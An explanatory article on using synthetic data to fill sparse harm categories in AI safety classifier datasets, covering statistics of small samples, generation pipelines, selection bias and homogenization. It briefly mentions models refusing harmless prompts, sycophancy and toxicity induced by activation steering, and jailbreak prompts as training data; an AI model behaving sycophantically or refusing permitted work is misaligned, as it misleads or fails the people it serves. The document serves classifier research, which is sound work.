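# Filling sparse harm categories with synthetic data and the biases this introduces

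## Why some harm categories have few real examples

A safety dataset is a collection of prompts, model responses or images, each labeled as harmful or safe, with harmful items also labeled by the kind of harm. AI developers use these datasets to train and test safety classifiers, also called guard models, which label inputs or outputs as harmful or safe. Some kinds of harm have thousands of examples in the data, while others have almost none. When developers have too few real examples, they often use a language model to write more. They then train and test classifiers on these synthetic examples, which can differ from real ones in ways that bias both the training and the tests.

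### Harm taxonomies and uneven counts

A harm taxonomy is the list of harm categories, such as self-harm instructions or financial fraud, into which a dataset sorts harmful content. Each category has a written definition so that different annotators label the same text the same way. There is no standard taxonomy. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a guard model from NVIDIA, uses an earlier taxonomy of 13 core categories with finer ones beneath them. It adds economic harm because the earlier taxonomy did not explicitly cover harms like predatory lending. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset of images and text, has 15 categories and 55 finer classes.

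Splitting a harm category into finer classes gives more information but leaves fewer cases in each class, and the counts can become very uneven. In the main image collection of *SafeVision* (2025), the training set has 324,322 sexual images and 250 self-harm images. The test set has 1,155 images of weapons and substance abuse, 31 of crime, 26 of animal cruelty and 15 of self-harm. Crime, animal cruelty and self-harm are sparse categories, which have too few real examples to train on or to measure precisely.

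Part of the unevenness comes from how the categories are defined. In *Falcon* (2025), another safety dataset of text and images, "illegal activity" and "unethical behavior" grew large because so many other harms also count as one or the other. "Unlicensed advice" overlaps with little else and stayed small. Developers can even out the shares by discarding cases from the big categories. *DT-Guard* (2026) did this across nine risk types, cutting 1.12 million samples to about 812,000. This keeps the big categories from dominating training but adds no real cases to the small ones.

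### Where the scarcity comes from

The simplest cause is that the harm is rare in traffic. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) described OpenAI's text moderation system in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. Among the user prompts they sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful content with threats. At the lower rate, annotators would have to read about 118,000 prompts to find 20 examples.

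The law prevents developers from freely collecting some other material. Possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM), for example, is a crime in most countries. In mid-November OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document that reports a model's data, performance and limits, for a classifier that detects such images. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, explain that OpenAI trained and evaluated the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US nonprofit that runs the CyberTipline for reports of abuse. Generating images instead would not avoid the problem, since the classifier's target includes AI-generated CSAM.

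In the card's evaluation, the classifier's main signal also flagged only about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged "Black", against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported, a gap that an overall average would hide. Rodriguez and colleagues draw the worrying conclusion on the condition that the test set is "true to life", which outsiders cannot check because they are not allowed to possess the images. OpenAI ran a separate evaluation on user-uploaded images. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Reviewers would spend far less time on false alarms. But the comparison leaves out any abusive image that both tools missed, so it cannot show what share of all abusive images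 the classifier catches.

Privacy and annotator welfare limit collection even where the law permits it. Markov and colleagues masked personal information in their production data and withheld the test set that contained it, for privacy and legal reasons. Singh and colleagues point out that labeling harmful material requires protecting annotators' welfare. They use generated data for categories that are "scarce, legally restricted, or unsafe for annotators to produce directly".

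A fourth cause affects model responses rather than prompts. A classifier that checks responses needs harmful responses to learn from, and a model that reliably refuses does not produce them. *Falcon* gives some indication of this, since more than 80% of its instructions are harmful but 61.2% of its responses are safe. A developer can still get harmful responses from an older model, or from one without safeguards, but these show how a different model behaves.

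These causes need different remedies. Searching more helps only when examples are rare. When the law restricts access to them, the work requires an authorized partner. When a model has stopped producing a behavior, the shortage is partly good news, and it makes sense to report an upper bound on the behavior's rate. Synthetic data is often used in all of these cases, which makes it easy to forget what was missing.

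### Three quantities that need different samples

People want to know at least three things about a harm category: its frequency (the share of all real traffic that falls into it), a classifier's recall (the share of truly harmful cases that it flags), and how often a model responds harmfully to requests in the category. This last rate depends on the model, so it can change with every new version even if the traffic and the classifier stay the same.

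Estimating a harm category's frequency requires a random sample of traffic, including harmless messages. Estimating recall requires a representative sample of only the harmful cases. Estimating the harmful-response rate requires a representative sample of requests in the category, together with the model's answers. Developers cannot estimate frequency from synthetic examples, because they decide how many to make. They can use synthetic examples to estimate recall or the harmful-response rate, but the accuracy of those estimates depends on how closely the examples resemble real cases.

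A hypothetical classifier covers 12 harm categories. Eleven have ample real data, but the twelfth has only 20 real cases. The classifier flags 12 of them, a recall of 60%. The developer therefore gives 20 seeds to a generator, the model that writes synthetic examples. A seed is a real case, topic or policy clause used as a starting point. The generator writes 1,000 cases, and the classifier flags 920 of them, or 92%. The real–synthetic gap is the difference between a quantity measured on real cases and the same quantity measured on synthetic ones. In this example, the gap in recall is 32 percentage points.

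It matters which figure is closer to the truth. If the category were as common as hateful threats in OpenAI's prompts, at 170 per million, the classifier would miss 68 of those 170 with 60% recall and about 14 with 92%.

### What 20 cases can show

The real figure of 60% is itself only an estimate. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval: a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For a proportion p̂ observed in n independent cases, the Wilson interval runs between

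(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It contains every true recall that would put the observed result within 1.96 standard errors. With 12 of 20 it runs from about 39% to 78%. The classifier might miss more than half of the real cases or fewer than a quarter.

That range is wide, but 92% lies well outside it. If the 20 real cases are a fair sample, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The size of the gap is uncertain, though, and could be anywhere from about 14 to 53 points even if the synthetic score is exactly 92%. The synthetic score looks much more precise, because the same formula gives a range of about 90% to 94% for 920 of 1,000. But the formula assumes 1,000 independent cases, and cases that share 20 seeds are not independent. Adding more synthetic cases also wouldn't narrow the range for recall on real cases.

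Many evaluations use a simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations are roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using it for small evaluations of language models. They simulated results on tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models whose true accuracy they knew, and counted how often each kind of interval contained that accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the simple formula's nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior stayed close to their stated level at every test size.

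The simple formula works reasonably well for 12 successes out of 20, giving an interval of about 39% to 81%, but it breaks down near 0% and 100%. For 19 out of 20 its upper limit is 105%, and for 20 out of 20 the interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The Wilson interval for a perfect score starts at n/(n + z²), or 84% for 20 cases. If a classifier had caught all 15 self-harm images in the *SafeVision* test set, the result would have shown only that its recall was probably above 80%.

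Bowyer and colleagues do not give a sample size above which the simple formula is safe, because it depends on the setting. They also warn that a large benchmark can still have subtasks too small for the formula, since each subtask needs its own interval. Similarly, if a test has 10,000 cases but only 20 in one harm category, the estimate for that category normally rests on those 20. A statistical model that also uses data from the other categories can sometimes make the estimate more precise, but it requires further assumptions.

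Zero events need separate treatment, and they come up often, since a good model may give no harmful response in the whole test. Suppose the true harmful-response rate is p. The chance of seeing no harmful response in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves this chance at 5% is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

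By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful responses is 1% after 300 trials without one. After 20 such trials the bound is 15% (14% if calculated exactly), so a developer with 20 clean results cannot rule out a harmful answer to one in every eight requests.

Estimating a recall near 60% to within five percentage points either way takes about 370 real cases. If a category is as rare as hateful threats are in OpenAI's data, a random sample would need about 2.2 million prompts to include that many.

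### Searching for more real cases

Nobody reads 2.2 million prompts for this purpose. The main alternative is active learning, in which the current classifier's scores help decide what people label next. OpenAI's 2023 system is a well-documented early example. Its taxonomy had five top-level categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), and the classifier also predicted three severe subcategories, including hateful threats. The team scored a large random batch of production data with the latest classifier. They then selected some texts at random, some with a high score in at least one category, and some with a score near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. Annotators labeled these texts, and the team retrained the classifier and repeated the cycle.

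Markov and colleagues tested this against random sampling. Both methods started from 6,000 labeled public examples. In each of three rounds, the classifier scored 500,000 production samples and the team picked about 2,000 to label. Some 40% of the samples that active learning selected had at least one harm label, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. The share of self-harm rose from 0.09% to 1.85%, or from about two cases a round to 37. Hateful threats rose from 0.03% to 0.67%, the largest multiple in the experiment at 22 times. (The multiple itself is shaky: 0.03% of the 6,000 or so random samples is about two cases.)

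Yet 0.67% of 2,000 is only 13 threats a round, so collecting 370 would take 28 rounds and about 55,000 labels. A 22-fold increase still yields few cases when the starting number is tiny, and none when the traffic contains no cases.

Choosing examples by the classifier's own scores can also leave out those most useful for training it. Based on the two frequencies in the paper, each batch of 500,000 would have contained roughly 85 to 150 hateful threats, of which about 13 reached the annotators. A limited labeling budget, spread over eight categories, explains part of the shortfall. But a classifier trained on few threats will also tend to give low scores to threats in unfamiliar wording. Examples chosen for their high scores also make a poor test set, because they make the classifier's recall look better than it is. Test cases therefore have to come from random sampling, which finds almost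 none for a rare category.

After several rounds, Markov and colleagues still had very few harmful cases in some subcategories, so they gave real ones to a language model as examples and sent the texts it wrote to annotators for labeling. They report a "nontrivial" improvement from adding these texts. When they instead generated twice as much data as their existing training set and took the labels from the prompts without checking them, the classifier got worse. They suspected that noise in the generated data interfered with the training of a model that already had plenty of good labels.

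That experience concerns training, but synthetic data is also used for testing, and errors affect the two uses differently. A synthetic test changes the measurement but not the classifier, so the developer in the invented example who reports 92% has the same classifier as one who reports 60%. Synthetic training data changes the classifier itself, which may learn to recognize the generator's style as well as the harm, or instead of it. Real test cases could expose that fault, but a sparse category has few of them. If the developer tests on more output from the same generator, a classifier that has learned the generator's style will score well.

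## How synthetic harm examples are made and which cases they miss

To make synthetic harm examples, developers usually choose which gaps to fill, collect seeds, prompt the generator, filter and label its output, remove duplicates, and then merge the rest with their real data. Each step can leave out some kinds of real case. If a classifier tends to miss those cases, its recall on the remaining examples will be higher than its recall on real cases, even if every remaining example is realistic.

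### Choosing which gaps to fill

The simplest way to find gaps in a dataset is to count the examples in each category. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) describes an open-source system that scans files for sensitive or malicious content. It has seven categories, such as credentials and medical records, and 51 subcategories. Dobrovolskyi capped each subcategory at 5,000 samples and used GPT-4 to write more for those with few. Synthetic examples make up 50.7% of the 78,358 samples in the final training set. Generated borderline cases, such as dangerous documents that look safe, make up another 7.8%.

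Counting examples reveals gaps only in categories already on the list. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a July report on an open classifier for user prompts, uses a much longer list, with 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories (some of them for harmless content). The dataset has 1.26 million records, an average of about 430 per subcategory, including translations and reformatted copies. The narrow subcategories make the generator go beyond the most obvious version of each harm. If asked only for fraud, it might write the same few scams repeatedly. But it still gets no request for a scam that nobody thought to list, so the dataset has no examples of it.

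In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team instead used a language model's internal activity to find gaps in the seed examples. The team trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break this activity into thousands of features, each active on only a few inputs. A judge model, which labels or filters examples in place of a person, scored how relevant each feature was to safety. The team then listed the relevant features that no seed example activated, generated prompts from descriptions of those features, and kept only the prompts that activated the intended feature.

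The resulting examples covered 99.74% of the target features, while the same number of untargeted safety prompts left many uncovered. The high coverage is unsurprising, because the team selected the prompts for hitting their targets. The training results are a better test, and they are mixed. A model trained on 4,000 existing safety examples and 4,000 targeted ones reached a safety accuracy of 77.75%, compared with 72% when untargeted synthetic examples replaced the targeted ones. The whole gain came from one error rate, apparently refusals of harmless prompts, which fell from 36% to 20.5%. The success rate of attacks rose slightly, from 20% to 24%. The search reaches only concepts that the model already represents, so it may miss a fraud scheme that appeared after the model's training.

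Developers sometimes choose gaps by style as well as by topic. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, trained a Polish safety classifier with five categories. Most of their training text consisted of statements, while the prompts in their main benchmark were instructions to a model, along the lines of "write how to". They therefore wrote all their synthetic examples as instructions. These made up only 4.9% of the training data, but removing them cut the benchmark score from 0.633 to 0.472. (The score is macro F1. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful, and macro F1 averages it over the categories.)

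This is good evidence that a small amount of well-targeted synthetic data can matter. But Górski and his coauthors matched the data's style to the same benchmark they used to measure the gain, and they also set the classifier's decision thresholds on it. Only 31 of the benchmark's 520 prompts concern self-harm. The result provides little evidence about how the classifier handles self-harm messages in any other form, such as a person describing their own distress.

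For NVIDIA's guard model, Singh and colleagues ran an eight-stage synthetic data pipeline, from seed collection to labeling. They used it mainly to produce refusals and jailbreak patterns, which are ways of wording a prompt to get around a model's safeguards. Their list of data sources runs roughly from largest to smallest, and synthetic data comes last. Refusals are easier to get than harmful text because safety-trained models write them readily.

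### Seeds and style anchors

The real cases used as seeds limit what the generator is likely to write. If one pattern of abuse makes up 5% of a category, the chance that 20 randomly chosen cases include no example of it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A generator working from those 20 seeds might still produce the pattern, but nothing in its instructions suggests it. Developers often lack a random sample. If they found their seeds by looking for high classifier scores, the generator will write variations on cases that the classifier already catches.

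Even with good seeds, generated text can be too grammatical and explicit to resemble what people type. The *HaloGuard 1.0* pipeline counters this with style anchoring. For each new prompt, the system retrieves an existing prompt on a related topic, and the generator copies its length, tone and surface vocabulary. In the same call, the generator writes a harmful prompt and a harmless twin with similar wording, so that style does not indicate the label. The developers also found that generated prompts tend to be about one length band longer than requested, so they adjusted the length targets to compensate.

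Anchoring has limits, especially for sparse categories. Many of the anchors come from other safety datasets rather than directly from users. The developers removed low-quality prompts and roleplay jailbreaks from the anchor pools, but some real abuse fits both descriptions. Rare harms have few real prompts to retrieve, so their synthetic examples probably resemble prompts about more common topics in style. The published benchmark scores are for the complete system, so they do not show how much anchoring contributed.

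Singh and colleagues tried using a pipeline to write prompts and image captions, then having annotators search approved collections for a photograph that fitted each caption. This was 25–30% slower than giving annotators real images and asking them to write the prompts. When annotators found no match, they could skip the item or use a different image, so scenes that nobody had photographed, or that the approved collections did not include, were left out. Those may well be the rare scenes that the synthetic captions were supposed to add.

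### Refusals and gaps in knowledge

Most commercial models refuse to write some harmful text, and a separate content filter may block the request before the model answers. The share of examples lost this way can vary widely between categories. In the *Baszta* project, Górski and colleagues kept 272 sexual examples and discarded 12 refusals, a loss of about 4%. For self-harm, the filter on the same service let through only 14 of 200 requests.

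They respected the filter and built the self-harm examples from templates, combining lists of verbs, targets, actions and contexts into short instructions. This solved the shortage, and synthetic examples made up about 40% of the self-harm training data. But a template produces only the combinations its author put in, so the synthetic examples miss people who hint at a plan or ask an apparently innocent question for a dangerous reason.

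Translation causes similar losses. *HaloGuard 1.0* used models to translate its English prompts into other languages, for 46 languages in all. The models typically refused to translate 5% to 20% of the harmful prompts in a language, and more in languages with little training data. They translated most of the harmless prompts.

The smaller *HaloGuard* model wrongly flags 68.5% of safe prompts in South Asian languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. The developers partly blame refusals and say these groups have the smallest shares of harmful training examples. But the shares in their own table are 28.7% and 30.1% for these groups, and only 25.4% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean together. The model wrongly flags just 22.5% of safe prompts in those three languages. Refusals may still have hurt the results by removing particular kinds of prompts, but the shares alone can't show whether they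 did.

A developer can avoid most refusals by using an "uncensored" model, one trained to comply with any request. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* to build a collection of harmful texts in ten categories. They used a 7-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. Small models store less information, which also causes cases to be missed. A model cannot write a convincing example of current drug slang or a new scam script if its training data didn't include it. Developers can find refusals in the logs but not these gaps, because the model writes something plausible and more familiar instead.

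### Filtering and labeling

Generators produce a lot of unusable text, so their output needs filtering. *HaloGuard* found, for example, that a Swahili refusal had entered its data under a harmless label. It now drops any translation that is too similar in meaning to one of 16 standard refusals. Another rule removes translations that repeat any two-word phrase four or more times. This catches broken output, but real harassment also repeats phrases, so the rule would remove faithful translations of it too.

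Judge models can do more harm because they judge content. The *HaloGuard* pipeline used one to check that translations kept their harmful intent. In a trial with Amharic, the judge rejected 29 of 30 harmful translations that manual review found to be accurate. The check would have removed nearly all the harmful Amharic data. The developers caught the problem because someone reviewed the rejections, and they switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

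Many teams check only the texts their filter kept. Chu and colleagues generated 2,500 texts and used OpenAI's moderation classifier to select the harmful ones, which left 1,357. Two annotators read 400 of these and agreed, after discussion, that all were harmful. By the rule of three, this means less than about 0.75% of the kept texts were harmless. The check doesn't cover the 1,143 rejected texts. If a quarter of those were harmful, the filter discarded 17% of all the harmful texts, probably the less obvious ones.

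This affects any later test on the data. The moderation classifier would score 100% recall on the 1,357 texts because it chose them, and another classifier that makes similar mistakes would also score too well. A judge can introduce the same bias by editing. The *HaloGuard* judge rewrites prompts that drift from the written policy so that they fit it better, which may make borderline cases less borderline.

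Labels also need checking. Dobrovolskyi compared every generated sample with the taxonomy's required format, but a correctly formatted sample can still be mislabeled. When two reviewers relabeled 200 documents from the system's two test sets, they confirmed that 15 of the original labels were wrong. The classifier had disagreed with all 15, so there may have been other wrong labels that it agreed with.

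### Removing duplicates and merging

Removing duplicates stops a dataset from counting one idea many times, which is useful when generated texts resemble one another. But real abuse also contains duplicates. If one scam script accounts for 30% of real fraud messages, a deduplicated dataset might contain it only once. A classifier that misses the script would then fail one test case but miss 30% of fraud messages in use. Developers who want to measure recall per message need to record how many times each text occurred, even if they delete the copies.

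Developers also need to keep related examples on the same side of the split between training and test data. The *HaloGuard* compiler assigns a base prompt, its harmless twin, its translations and its reformatted copies as one unit. Merging public datasets can also put test items in the training data by accident. Górski and colleagues found that 899 of the 900 items in a public Polish safety benchmark were already in their training data, so they stopped using it as a test.

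The merge can reduce the amount of existing data. Dobrovolskyi started with 77,456 records from existing sources, including 50,000 descriptions of software vulnerabilities. Rebalancing cut the existing records to 32,470. This was a reasonable way to stop one source from dominating, but most of the training set was then synthetic.

In a sparse category, the real cases can have almost no effect on the statistics. If the developer in the invented example pools the 20 real and 1,000 synthetic cases, the classifier catches 932 of 1,020, for a reported recall of 91%. Including the real cases changes recall by less than a percentage point.

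### Three types of missing data

Statisticians distinguish three ways in which data can be missing, and the distinction determines what a developer can repair.

- **Missing completely at random:** the chance that a case is missing has nothing to do with the case. A server that fails on every tenth request, whatever the request contains, would have this effect. The remaining cases are fewer but still representative.
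- **Missing at random:** the chance depends only on information that the developer has for every case, including the missing ones, such as language. Among cases in the same language, the missing ones are like the rest. (The name is confusing, since the losses are random only within each group.)
- **Missing not at random:** the chance still depends on something unrecorded after the developer has accounted for everything recorded. Refusals that remove the most explicit requests within each language are an example, if nobody has recorded how explicit the requests were.

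Refusals, gaps in knowledge and judge filters usually leave data missing not at random. Which cases go missing depends on how explicit, specialized or ambiguous they are, and those properties also affect whether a classifier will flag them. A larger sample from the same pipeline does not help, because it misses the same cases. Standard forms of multiple imputation, which fill in missing values several times to show the uncertainty, assume that the data are missing at random.

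Better records can sometimes make a problem easier to manage, though they can't help with cases that never came up during generation. The *HaloGuard* developers keep rejected and rewritten prompts in audit logs, and each refused translation has an English original. They could run the classifier on the originals and compare its recall on prompts whose translation was refused with its recall on prompts that were translated. Similar recall would suggest that the refusals did little harm to the measurement, while a difference would show the direction of the bias.

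### How missing cases change measured recall

Suppose 40% of the real cases in a category are oblique, meaning they hint at the harm or hide it behind an innocent question, and the other 60% are overt. A classifier catches 30% of the oblique cases and 80% of the overt ones, so its true recall is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 80% = 60%. The generation pipeline preserves 10% of the oblique cases and 90% of the overt ones.

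| | Oblique | Overt | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of real cases | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Recall | 30% | 80% | 60% |
| Share that survive generation | 10% | 90% | 58% |
| Share of synthetic cases | 7% | 93% | 100% |

The measured recall is (0.04 × 30% + 0.54 × 80%) / 0.58, or about 77%. This is 17 points too high, even though the classifier performs exactly as well on each synthetic case as on its real equivalent.

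In general, if s is the survival rate of each kind of case and r is the recall on it,

measured recall − true recall = Cov(s, r) / s̄,

where Cov is the covariance over the real cases and s̄ is the average survival rate. The bias is zero if survival and recall are unrelated, however many cases are lost. It is positive when easy cases survive more often. For a given covariance it grows as the average survival rate falls. Here it is 0.096 / 0.58, or 0.17.

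If recall on overt cases is 80%, this kind of selection could explain only part of the gap between 60% and 92% in the invented example, because removing every oblique case would raise measured recall only to 80%. For measured recall to reach 92%, the synthetic overt cases would also have to be easier than the real ones, perhaps because the harm in them is more explicit.

The bias can also lower measured recall. If 90% of the oblique cases survive and only 10% of the overt ones, measured recall falls to 37%. A content filter that looks for explicit words could cause this by blocking overt requests and letting oblique ones through. A developer who asks for especially well-disguised prompts could have the same effect. In Dobrovolskyi's tests, the classifier correctly labeled 68 of 100 synthetic medical documents but 82 of 100 public clinical transcriptions. Whatever the cause, the synthetic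 test was harder, so a synthetic score is not necessarily an upper limit on performance on real data.

### When reweighting works

If the developer can tell oblique cases from overt ones, they can correct the estimate by measuring recall separately in each group, or stratum, and weighting the results by the groups' shares of real cases instead of their shares of the synthetic data. This gives 60% again. In a synthetic set of 1,000, each of the 69 oblique cases then counts almost six times as much as it would in an unweighted average.

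The correction requires the true share of each stratum, which is hard to estimate in a sparse category. If 8 of the 20 real cases are oblique, the 95% Wilson interval for the true share of oblique cases runs from about 22% to 61%. The reweighted recall could then range from 49% to 69%, even if the recall within each stratum were known exactly. This range is narrower than the 39% to 78% interval from the 20 real cases alone, but only because reweighting assumes that synthetic and real cases in the same stratum are equally easy to catch.

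The real cases are a weak check on that assumption. If the classifier catches 2 of the 8 real oblique cases, the 95% Wilson interval for its recall on them is about 7% to 59%. Synthetic cases could be far easier or somewhat harder than real ones, and this comparison might not detect the difference.

The developer must also have chosen the right strata. Splitting cases by language does not help if refusals depend on how explicit a request is. Finer strata make the assumption more believable, but they leave fewer real cases for estimating each stratum's share, and some strata may contain no synthetic cases.

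Reweighting cannot correct for an empty stratum, because zero cases remain zero at any weight. If no oblique cases survive, the developer can measure the classifier's 80% recall on overt cases but not its recall on oblique ones, which make up 40% of real cases. True recall could then be anywhere from 48%, if the classifier misses every oblique case, to 88%, if it catches them all. The developer can report that range or find some real oblique cases.

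### When synthetic and real cases give similar results

Synthetic tests do not always mislead. Dobrovolskyi's classifier scored 95.0% on 1,000 synthetic documents and 93.8% on 500 from public datasets. The public test covers only four of the seven categories. On those four, the synthetic score works out to 93.2%, which is even closer to the public score, although the two scores for medical documents differ by 14 points.

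The other three categories are credentials, financial records and confidential documents, for which Dobrovolskyi found no usable public benchmark. The classifier got its highest score, 98.3%, on these categories, but Dobrovolskyi made both the synthetic test documents and the training data, so the score has no outside check. Good agreement on the other four categories is some reason to trust it. However, those categories had public data because their documents are easier to obtain, and those documents may also be easier to imitate.

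A more direct method is to rewrite real text and compare the two versions. In a 2026 study, researchers had a model rewrite 200 real posts, kept 184 pairs of originals and rewrites, and found no significant difference between the two versions in their tests. This design is stronger than comparing two unrelated collections because each rewrite has the same subject as its original. The result is evidence against the view that machine-written wording always changes how a system responds.

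It does not rule out a modest difference. If a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a classifier flags the text, differed within 20% of the pairs, the 95% interval for the average difference would extend about 6.5 percentage points either way. The 16 lost posts, 8% of the original sample, also matter if the model refused them or softened them beyond recognition.

Rewriting a real post is also easier than inventing one. The post already establishes who is speaking, what they want, how openly they say it and which details they leave out, so the model only has to change the wording and keep the rest. An indirect post can stay indirect, and a random sample of posts will contain indirect and overt cases in roughly their real proportions. A model that invents 1,000 cases from 20 seed examples has to supply all of this itself, including the proportions.

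A developer with a sparse category could run the paired comparison on the few real cases available, but 20 pairs would reveal only a very large difference. For the difference to be significant in an exact two-sided test at the 5% level, the classifier would have to flag at least six rewrites whose originals it missed, and miss no rewrites whose originals it flagged. A real–synthetic gap of 25 percentage points, a net difference of five pairs, would not be significant.

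## Why generated examples resemble one another

The 1,000 synthetic cases in the invented example probably resemble one another more than 1,000 real cases would, because they come from only 20 seeds and a single generator. This tendency, called homogenization, means that a classifier has less to learn from, and a tester gets fewer independent results, than would be expected from a set of that size.

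### Where the sameness comes from

A language model writes by sampling one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and likely tokens come up most often. Developers usually send the same request many times, and each call runs without access to the earlier outputs. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points out that a model with no memory of earlier batches keeps returning to its most probable outputs. Raising the temperature, a setting that gives unlikely tokens a better chance, varies the wording more than the ideas.

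Chat models receive each request inside a template, with markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues) found that these templates make answers to open-ended requests more similar in meaning, even at high temperature.

Training from human preferences can narrow the output further. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to score an answer as more helpful if a base model, one without this later training, gave it a higher probability. The researchers call this typicality bias. If α is its strength and β is the penalty for moving away from the base model, then among equally good answers the trained model's probabilities are proportional to

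(base model's probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

Suppose a base model would write three equally suitable fraud scripts 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. With γ = 2, the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%, so the rarest script loses about four-fifths of its share even though no rater thought it worse.

Typicality bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues followed one model family through training and scored the diversity of its poems as one minus their average similarity. The score fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then to 10.8% after preference training. The larger drop came before any preference data was used. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), one version of a model lost most of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning and another in preference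 training. The loss is also not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more diverse than the data they should match, and that fine-tuning can correct diversity in either direction. This correction requires enough real data to establish how diverse the outputs should be.

Generated examples also resemble one another when they are rewritten from only a few real examples, or seeds. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, isolated the effect of the number of seeds using about 7,400 grade-school math training problems. They built seven synthetic training sets of similar size, ranging from 0.1% of the problems (about seven seeds) with 999 rewrites each to 10% with nine rewrites each. They then fine-tuned a small language model on each set. Accuracy on real test problems tended to rise with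 the number of seeds, and it correlated very strongly with their diversity score (r = 0.973). With only seven sets, any measure that rises steadily with the number of seeds would probably correlate well with accuracy, so this isn't strong evidence for that particular score.

A model trained on one rewrite of every problem did better than a model trained on the original problems, so rewriting did no harm here when there were plenty of seeds. The hypothetical developer has only 20 seeds, which is near the low end of the range, between the sets with about 15 and 37.

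### Variety within a text and across a set

Homogenization is a property of a set of texts, so measures of variety within one text can't detect it. For example, a scam message can have a rich vocabulary and still describe the same scam as the 49 messages before it.

One measure of variety within a text is MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity. It tracks the ratio of distinct words to total words through the text and starts a new count whenever the ratio falls to a threshold, usually 0.72. The score is the average number of words between restarts, so a text that rarely repeats words scores high.

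The simplest measure of diversity for a set of texts is the compression ratio, their combined size divided by their size after compression with a program such as gzip. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio means low diversity. N-gram diversity compares the number of different word sequences of a given length with the total number of such sequences. Longer texts tend to look more repetitive on both measures, so researchers often cut texts to a common length first.

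These two measures detect shared wording and can miss the same idea expressed in different words. Embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, partly solve this. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning and near 0 for unrelated ones. But two texts on one subject are similar even if they make different points, so a similarity score needs a baseline. The best baseline is the similarity among real cases, and 20 real cases give only a rough estimate of it.

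### Activation steering for safety data

Developers can also change the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text, instead of its prompt. Activation steering adds a vector that represents a concept, such as toxicity, to these activations. The new activation is h + λv, where h is the original activation, v is the concept vector and λ is the steering strength. In the simplest method, v is the average activation on examples that show the concept minus the average on examples that do not.

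Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, tested whether activation steering produces good training data for safety classifiers. They used four concepts: hallucination, sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of accuracy), toxicity, and unfaithfulness to a supplied document. They compared four ways of calculating the steering vector. In the first part, they steered two sizes of one open model at ten strengths. A judge model scored how strongly each response showed the concept, which they call success, and another model scored coherence.

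Stronger steering generally raised success and lowered coherence. It also reduced diversity across the set of responses, as measured by compression, in seven of the eight combinations of model and concept. Diversity within single responses fell less, and for toxicity and unfaithfulness it hardly changed, so a developer who read the responses one at a time could easily miss the loss of diversity across the set.

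In the second part, they replaced the real violating examples in a classifier's training data with steered responses from the smaller model and kept the compliant examples the same. They did this for every concept and method at seven strengths, making 112 runs, and tested each classifier on real data. For comparison, they also trained two classifiers per concept, one using the real violating examples and one using responses from prompting the model to misbehave. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier rates a random violating example above a random compliant one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

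| Concept | Real examples | Prompted | Best steered | Steered runs that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

Real examples scored highest on all four concepts, sometimes by a wide margin. The best steered data beat prompted data on three, but this comparison favors steering because it sets the best of 28 test scores against a single prompting score. When the steered run is chosen by validation score instead, steering still leads on sycophancy and unfaithfulness but falls just below prompting on hallucination, with a test score of 0.988. Length may explain part of the sycophancy advantage, since the sycophancy prompts asked for at most two sentences while steered responses could run to 256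 tokens.

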